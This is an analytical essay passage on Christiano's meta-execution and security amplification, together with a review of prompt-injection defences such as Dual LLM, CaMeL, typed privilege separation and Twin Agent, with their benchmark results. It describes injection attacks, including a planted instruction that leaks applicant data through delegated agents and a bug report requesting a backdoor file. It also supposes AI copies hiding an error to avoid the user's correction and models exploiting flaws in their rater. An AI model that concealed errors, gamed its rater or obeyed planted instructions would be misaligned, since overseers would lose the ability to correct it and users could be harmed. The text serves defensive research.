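An idea can spread without an outside attacker, because ordinary human habits already favour ideas that reinforce themselves. One commenter on a later post about HCH therefore preferred to compare its failures with attractors, which are states that a system tends to fall into and stay in, rather than with adversarial inputs, which somebody designs to fool a system. Adversarial inputs are almost impossible to rule out, but they do little harm if nobody is looking for them. The commenter thought attractors would be easier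 to get rid of, since changing how the system is set up may be enough.

Christiano thought that security and reliability amplification could probably solve the problem of spreading patterns, because both can be applied to groups as well as individuals. He also found the subject complicated and confusing, and said it mainly lacked tools for analysis.

### Innocent questions that add up to a bad plan

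A group can also build something harmful out of harmless questions. Saunders warned about one such split, between the question of what the user values and the question of which action is best according to those values. Splitting can also hide a bad purpose, since a request that is harmful only as a whole may look harmless in each of its parts.

In a discussion with Christiano, Saunders worked out how the pair of questions could lead a system to act against its user even if every copy answers its own question honestly. Suppose the description of the user's values is slightly wrong. The copies that look for the best action may realise that the user would correct the description if she knew about the error. Judged by the faulty description, a correction would make things worse, so the best action may include hiding the error from her.

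Christiano replied that the question about the best action is never reliably safe, even with a very good description of the user's values and only a mild search for the best action. He recommended instead asking "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" This question treats the values as a guess about a real person, so a sensible answer might be to consult the user before acting. When the copies plan backwards from a goal, they should also recognise that a step such as stopping the user from interfering is bad. He said he didn't know exactly what the copies would have to do to stay corrigible.

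The two questions are easy to confuse. Wei Dai had assumed that the description of the user's values would include the system's uncertainty about them, and that the search for the best action would account for it. He guessed that more than 80 per cent of readers had been confused too. If people who study the scheme can miss the difference, a copy that sees only a few words at a time can't be expected to notice it without explicit rules.

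For this reason, Christiano thought the human in the scheme had to be sensible and also know which kinds of optimisation to avoid because they make a group incorrigible. A sufficiently paranoid person might manage this already, but Christiano was counting mainly on progress in the theory.

Wei Dai doubted that copies with so little to read could be corrigible at all. To help a user, he himself has to build up a picture of the user, use it to work out what the request means, and balance the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. Much of this draws on knowledge and judgment that he can't put into words, as with the skilled translator, and copies that receive only fragments can't use that knowledge. He expected them to take requests too literally and not realise that they had misunderstood.

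Wei Dai saw the same dilemma in having the copies learn what they lack from books or from people outside the system. If the copies ask an outside expert large questions, an attack could corrupt the expert, and the copies would learn from the corrupted version. If they ask only tiny questions, they won't get the knowledge they need. He saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

Christiano answered with a less demanding notion of corrigibility. Wei Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and said the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought that agents can avoid deliberate concealment much more reliably than they can avoid every misunderstanding, and that an agent that doesn't conceal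 anything will have its mistakes corrected. He agreed that the agent must be competent enough for this to work, so the dispute is largely about whether copies that see only fragments would be.

One critic of HCH pointed out that even a perfect HCH would lie to or manipulate its users whenever the person it is built from would do so, given enormous resources and time to think. This problem is unrelated to splitting, because an agent with good intentions can decide that deception is justified, and a faithful copy of its judgment will decide the same.

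### Why Christiano gave up on meta-execution alone

Christiano later wrote that meta-execution can't provide security on its own, but he gave no reason there and doesn't seem to have published a specific one elsewhere.

His other writing suggests some candidates, though he may have had something else in mind. In 2018 he accepted that a group can be incorrigible even when all its members are corrigible, and that avoiding this takes theoretical knowledge that meta-execution doesn't supply. Meta-execution specifies how copies exchange messages, but not which questions they should ask. He also accepted that some human abilities disappear when copies split every task.

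Discussion of the idea then nearly stopped. One reader of the proposal, who had found only one passing reference to security amplification and meta-execution on the forum LessWrong in three years, asked whether the problem no longer seemed important or was so hard that nobody had new ideas. The only reply was that both schemes sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. This doubt is unproven, but Christiano's own examples of groups that go wrong support it.

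Meta-execution could also introduce new flaws. Another reader compared splitting a task to programming, because mistakes are possible in both. A tree might protect its copies from every dangerous phrase and still contain a badly chosen sub-question that an attacker can exploit. Christiano's scheme guards against weaknesses in the starting agent, but this weakness would lie in how the copies work together.

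### Weaknesses that training adds

Splitting doesn't remove the weaknesses that training introduces, and every round uses a newly trained model. For example, a change to a picture that no person would notice may make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Some models may also be unable to represent or learn a secure way of behaving, however good their teacher is. Christiano therefore hoped at most for systems as secure as the learning algorithm allows.

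A commenter on Saunders's post distinguished choosing a training goal from getting a model to adopt it, and used evolution to show how the second step can fail. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, yet it produced humans, who pursue many other things. Similarly, a model trained on a secure tree's answers could give those answers in training while pursuing something else. The commenter thought this was the most likely reason that efforts to build aligned AI would fail.

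Some training methods also act as attacks on the supervisor. If developers reward a model for answers that the amplified system rates highly, training may find answers that earn high ratings by exploiting flaws in the rater. Christiano mentioned one possible defence, keeping the model close to an imitation of the amplified system so that it can't drift far towards unusual answers. He called such measures tricky but perhaps helpful. He thought the flaws needed fixing anyway, because a competitive system has to search many possible actions for the one that rates best, and this search can find the same flaws.

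The reader who worried about badly split tasks answered that searches inside the tree are probably safer. The copies know something about the situation, so they can decide how many options to consider and avoid generating ones that might fool the rater. A training algorithm follows the same limits in every situation, because its designers set them in advance.

Security amplification can't solve the problem of supervising the training. It depends on distillation to limit the computation it needs, and distillation works only if the supervisor understands what the model is doing well enough to rate it correctly. That understanding therefore has to come from somewhere else. According to Saunders, Christiano also thought it might be possible to let the copies read more, accept that they are insecure, and then train the final model specifically to behave acceptably in the worst case. Security would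 then depend entirely on that training.

### Tests with people in place of the copies

Christiano pointed out that researchers could test his claims without waiting for powerful AI, by having people play the copies. He proposed one experiment in which people evaluate arguments or make decisions abstractly, through messages and pointers, and researchers check whether the results are at least as good as when people read everything directly. In a second experiment, researchers pick a simple idea and test whether people can make decisions without ever encountering it, even when someone designs the inputs to expose them to it.

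The second experiment replaces the dangerous phrase with a harmless idea, such as solitaire, and the attackers win if a participant reads or thinks of it. Researchers could measure security directly by counting how many inputs the attackers need to try with and without splitting, but they would have to rely on participants to report their thoughts.

Christiano had spent part of a summer trying out meta-execution in a programming project called *dwimmer*. The project made him significantly more optimistic about claims like these, although he remained unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming. His optimism is one person's impression of his own system, and he didn't describe any attempt to attack it.

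Nobody seems to have published results from either experiment as he proposed it. Ought's work with film reviews comes closest to the evaluation test, and its unreliable results count somewhat against Christiano's optimism. But it doesn't show whether copies can avoid a chosen idea.

Researchers could now run that test with language models. They could train a model to fail whenever a certain phrase appears in its context, build a tree from copies of it, and let attackers who know the phrase try to make the copies write it to one another. This would cover only the first of Christiano's three cases, because his doubts about arguments and intuitions concern failures that the testers might not recognise.

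## What do defences against prompt injection show?

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an AI agent reads, to divert the agent from its task. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, separates direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in an email, web page or file that the agent reads later. Indirect injection is closer to Christiano's concern, because the user is honest and the attacker supplies only part of the input.

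*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes bugs in a public code repository. A stranger files a report that describes a real bug and then asks for a new file called backdoor.py. The model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's report as one text, and it may act on both.

Several defences against prompt injection limit what the deciding model reads, and Christiano's hope for security depends on the same measure. Their builders wanted to protect products and didn't set out to test his ideas, but their results are evidence about parts of that hope from language models under actual attack.

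### Keeping untrusted text away from the agent that acts

The best-known of these designs comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It uses two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, for instance to send email. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system goes through four steps:

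1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. It then tells the controller to have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1.
3. The controller gives the quarantined model the text of the email and stores the summary as $VAR2. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

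The privileged model never receives the email or the summary, so instructions hidden in the email can't reach it. Security engineers call this kind of design privilege separation, and have used it in operating systems since the early 2000s to isolate the part of a program that interacts with outsiders from the part that has authority.

Willison's variables serve some of the same purpose as Christiano's pointers, since an agent can pass them on unread, though Willison doesn't mention meta-execution. In meta-execution, a copy can open any pointer it holds, and protection depends on keeping messages small. Willison's privileged model can't open a variable, because the controller never sends it the contents.

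Meta-execution would break up the email so that no copy reads enough of it to be manipulated, whereas Willison lets one model read all of it and protects only the model that acts. His pattern can therefore show what an attacker is still able to do when the model that acts never sees the attacker's words, but not whether small fragments are safe to read.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and the protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. A hijacked model might also write a summary that persuades the user to copy private data to an attacker's website.

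A team at Google DeepMind found another weakness. Suppose the user says, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting," and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without detecting the change.

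Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind designed a system called CaMeL to prevent this. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before any model reads the untrusted text. Special software then runs the program and tags every value with its origin and who may read it. An address from an email counts as untrusted, so a rule about sending can block the message or require the user's approval.

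Because the plan comes first, the attacker can't add steps to it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model of such agents. Untrusted data can still affect which planned steps the program runs. If the program pays overdue invoices and files the rest, a false date can trigger a payment, but no text in an invoice can make the program delete the user's files.

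The fixed plan makes the agent less useful. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injections in the material that the agent reads. They used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own design, and to save computation they limited CaMeL's planning model to three attempts instead of the usual ten. They report that CaMeL completed about 35 per cent of tasks in the original paper, so the lower limit explains only a little of the loss. Someone must also write and maintain CaMeL's rules about who may receive what. If the rules leave too many decisions to the user, the user may start approving everything out of habit.

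### When every agent is secure but the group isn't

To conclude that a tree of secure copies is itself secure, Christiano needed a reason to believe that a group behaves well whenever all its members do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption for CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* They arranged agents in a tree where each parent can call its children as tools and each child treats its parent as its user. This is recursive delegation, except that the agents are specialists with different tools.

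In their example, the user asks the top agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants. One child agent fetches the applicants from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to send the data to an outside address. CaMeL works as intended in both agents, and neither changes its plan. But the top agent's program then puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent trusts its parent's requests, so it reads the planted instruction as a command and sends the data to both Julie and the outside address.

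Each agent followed a plan made from input it had reason to trust, yet the group leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond this example. They assume that a user can ask any agent to use any of its tools and pass the result to another tool. Under that assumption, in every tree of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data, some request lets that data change an agent's plan.

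They address this by splitting each request in two. The parent writes an instruction in ordinary language and sends any data separately as named values, which the child's planning model can't read. The software blocks any program that puts a tool's output into the instruction. A child might receive "Send the provided content to the recipient" along with two labels. This request is much like a question with unopened pointers.

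Peters-Gill and colleagues tried 949 attacks on each of five models. The table gives the percentage that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Data in a separate channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

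With CaMeL in each agent, only about nine of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, all by exploiting the gap between agents. The attacks came from a benchmark for single agents, so an attacker who targeted this gap could probably do better. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but for the same reason this doesn't show that it is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model tested.

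On AssetOpsBench, a separate test in which a top agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channel lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Ilia Shumailov, one of the researchers, also helped develop CaMeL, but the losses are large enough that bias in its favour seems a minor concern.

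Copies can also be less isolated than they look in a diagram of the tree. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, found that a compromise can spread from a parent agent to a new agent that inherits its memory. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, found that a model becomes easier to attack when it receives another model's internal state instead of text.

### Messages that can't hold a sentence

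An agent that isn't allowed to read untrusted data can't do a task that depends on the data's content. For example, the bug-fixing agent would have to guess which bug to fix. Willison had allowed one exception to his rule, for a quarantined model that sorts text into fixed categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them. Jacob and colleagues developed this into a general method.

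In type-directed privilege separation, the quarantined model may send the privileged model only four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. It can't send free text, but it may store text in a variable that the privileged model can't read. The privileged model can send anything to the quarantined model, because the quarantined model has no power to act.

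FIDES, another defence from 2025, has a similar option. But according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), FIDES was tested with the option switched off, so the tests give no evidence about it.

Jacob and colleagues tried their method on three tasks:

- A shopping agent looks for a product that meets the user's request, and one of the reviews contains an injection meant to stop it from buying the right one. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is.
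- A calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who tries to extract the user's private appointments. The quarantined model turns the emails into a list of time slots.
- A bug-fixing agent works from a report that also tells it to create an unrelated file. The quarantined model passes on the type of bug, the expected size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number, two line numbers and one of eight roles.

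| Task | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% → 0.0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% → 0.0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce the agent's success in the first two tasks, where results differed by three purchases in 500 and one meeting in 100. In the third, the agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the bug reports, which come from real software projects and explain the bugs in ordinary language that a list of line numbers can't replace. Wei Dai expected the same kind of loss from splitting up translation.

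The two scores for a review have 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations, so one review can convey at most log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits. That is far below the roughly 27 bits at which Christiano felt fairly safe. A single reviewer has even less influence than this, because the shopping agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. If five reviews give scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 for support and an attacker gets one of the 9s lowered to 0, the median stays at 8.

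The messages about bugs can be much larger. In a repository of 1,000 files with 1,000 lines each, one suspicious place takes about 32 bits: 10 for the file, 3 for the role and 19 for the first and last line. Four places take about 128 bits, more than the 100 bits that Christiano considered unsafe, but no attack succeeded. The protection seems to come from what the values can mean, since a line number doesn't give a model an instruction to follow. A limit on the number of possible messages may therefore be stricter than necessary for messages of this kind.

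Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could spell out a text. They used one fixed injection for each task and didn't search for numbers that might disrupt the agent, so their main evidence against such disruption is the argument that a number can't contain a command.

The method doesn't stop an attacker from lying. A rival who posts three of the five reviews can set the median without planting any instruction, and a hijacked quarantined model can send the bug-fixing agent to the wrong files. Jacob and colleagues leave misinformation out of their definition of prompt injection and list it as a limitation. *SPA* describes a more costly case where an agent makes the transfer its user asked for, but to a bank account number that an attacker supplied.

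*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also doubts that separating instructions from data will be enough, because false data can still do harm through the values an agent passes to its tools. Typed messages defend well against a phrase that makes an agent fail as soon as it reads it, but they do little against a misleading argument, because the quarantined model evaluates the argument alone and reports only a verdict.

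### How much text is safe to pass on?

Twin Agent, the design that Hu and colleagues compared with CaMeL, lets free text through but limits its length. This makes it the closest test of Christiano's belief that an attacker can do less with a short message. A Safe Agent changes the code but never sees the bug report. An Explore Agent reads the report and follows the Safe Agent's work. At each step, it may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 characters about what to do next. A separate language-model check blocks hints that look like injections.

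On 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, an undefended agent fixed 61.2 per cent of the bugs and followed 97.0 per cent of the injections. When nothing could pass from the agent that read the report to the agent that changed the code, no bugs were fixed and no injections were followed. With hints, the agent fixed 62.5 per cent of the bugs and followed none of the injections, at about twice the cost of the undefended agent.

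Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design with knowledge of how it worked. They could always make the Explore Agent forward a prepared hint. The check let at least one prepared hint through in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those (4.7 per cent of the total) the Safe Agent did what the attacker wanted. When they ran those 11 tasks five more times each, none of the 55 runs failed.

The failures were therefore largely random, and having several copies of the Safe Agent vote on each decision can correct random failures. Christiano had hoped for this combination of limited reading and voting. Without voting, though, one success in 21 is poor security against an attacker who can file another bug report, and it is far worse than that of the agent Christiano started from, which survives 10⁸ attempts.

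Hu and colleagues also varied the limit on hint length between 50 and 200 characters. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but made it easier to attack, as Christiano would have expected. At 100 characters, or about 17 words, the agent remained useful and was rarely fooled, but Christiano considered even seven freely chosen words unsafe.

### Splitting the input to look for attacks

Recursive delegation can also be used to filter inputs before they reach an agent. Shavit (2026), in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, built such a filter on a recursive language model. The filter is meant to catch both jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its own safety rules, and prompt injections, which try to change the model's task.

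The filter first tidies the text and decodes any passages that look encoded. It then cuts the text into overlapping segments and has a separate model call judge each one. The main model combines the judgments so that it can recognise an attack split across segments. Segmenting protects against attackers who bury an instruction in the middle of a long document, where a model that reads everything at once may overlook it.

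Shavit tested the filter on 400 attacks and 200 harmless prompts. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it caught 98.0 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 2.0 per cent of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 alone caught 59.57 per cent of the attacks. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 50 tries on average to get past the filter and about 2.5 to get past the model alone. Christiano wanted gains that multiply the difficulty of an attack, as this twentyfold increase does. But 50 tries are still very few, and nobody has shown that a second layer of splitting would multiply the number again.

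The comparison is doubtful. Shavit reports that the model alone wrongly blocked 1.67 per cent of the harmless prompts, but also that it had a precision of 100 per cent, which would mean that everything it blocked was an attack. The percentages don't fit the number of inputs either, because 59.57 per cent of 400 attacks and 1.67 per cent of 200 prompts aren't whole numbers. The baseline may come from a different set of inputs, in which case the size of the improvement is unknown.

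The filter tidies and decodes the text as well as splitting it, so even a sound baseline wouldn't show that splitting caused the improvement. A model that read the decoded text in one piece might do equally well. To find out, someone would have to test the decoding and the splitting separately, as Zhang and colleagues did for storage and recursion.

The test also included no attackers who adapted to the filter, and a language model wrote the harmless prompts. The filter took up to three times as long as the model alone. Shavit works for Silverfort, a security company, so an independent test would be especially valuable.

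A false alarm rate of 2 per cent can be a problem too. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the filter will block about 20 harmless inputs for every attack it catches. Willison objects to detectors in general because attackers look for the cases that a detector misses, and he considers even a 99 per cent detection rate inadequate. CaMeL's restrictions don't depend on recognising an attack, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

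### Will agents always fall for some injections?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data does not address the real difficulty. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent will refuse genuine claims if it ignores everything in such emails and pay false ones if it believes them.

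Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, an idea from the study of privacy, to an agent's actions. In privacy, the idea is that whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions the sender may share it. When the same test is applied to actions, an attacker succeeds by making a false claim about one of these factors that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

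Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the approval is real and the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker has invented the approval without contradicting anything the agent can check. Because the agent can't tell the situations apart, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore refuses a real approval with probability 1 − p and pays on an invented one with probability p. These error rates add up to 1, so the agent can lower one only by raising the other.

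The developer can still choose the better balance. Suppose 99 claims in 100 are real, refusing a real one costs $10, and paying a false one costs $500. Paying every claim then costs $5 per claim on average, and refusing every claim costs $9.90. But attackers who notice that the agent always pays will send more false claims, so the developer can't treat the share of real ones as fixed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the user had authorised an action. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In another test, an email assistant had permission only to read and summarise. An attacking model repeatedly rewrote its emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, and got the assistant to send a message in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios. The original emails had worked in less than 1 per cent.

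Those results are about detectors and ordinary models, not privilege separation. If a user asked a CaMeL agent only for a summary, its plan would have no step for sending anything, so no email it read could make it send one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that such designs also ignore true claims. The low completion rates for CaMeL and the lost bug fixes partly support this objection, though CaMeL's losses were smaller with stronger models.

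Explicit limits helped ordinary models as well. In one experiment, a colleague's email asked the assistant to take an internal action, which it was allowed to do, and to message an outsider, which its user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34 per cent of cases, but it never did so when the user had said that messages to outsiders needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65 per cent to 12 per cent.

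The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that defences are not futile, and that the proof doesn't show there will always be two indistinguishable situations. A signed approval or a call to the head of department would let the agent tell the real claim from the false one. But they argue that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of claims, while each method of checking covers only some of them, and they expect the problem to grow as agents work with less supervision.

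*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), written a year earlier, is more optimistic. It works through ten applications and concludes that suitable designs can make agents meaningfully secure without restricting them too much. The two positions are compatible if developers are willing to limit what each agent does. A refund agent that pays only claims listed in the accounts department's own records doesn't have to judge emails, but it can't help an employee whose approval nobody recorded.

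The proof also applies to a tree of copies. However the copies divide up the email, the tree has the same evidence in both situations, so it must pay with the same probability. Splitting can make it more likely that some copy thinks of calling the head of department, but it can't itself supply new evidence.

This is a smaller setback for Christiano than it may seem, because he defines an attack by its effect on the agent's intentions. A tree that checks everything it can and still pays a false claim has made a mistake while trying to help its user. A tree that obeys an instruction to empty the account has stopped trying to help. Privilege separation can prevent the tree from obeying such an instruction, even where no design can rule out paying a false claim.
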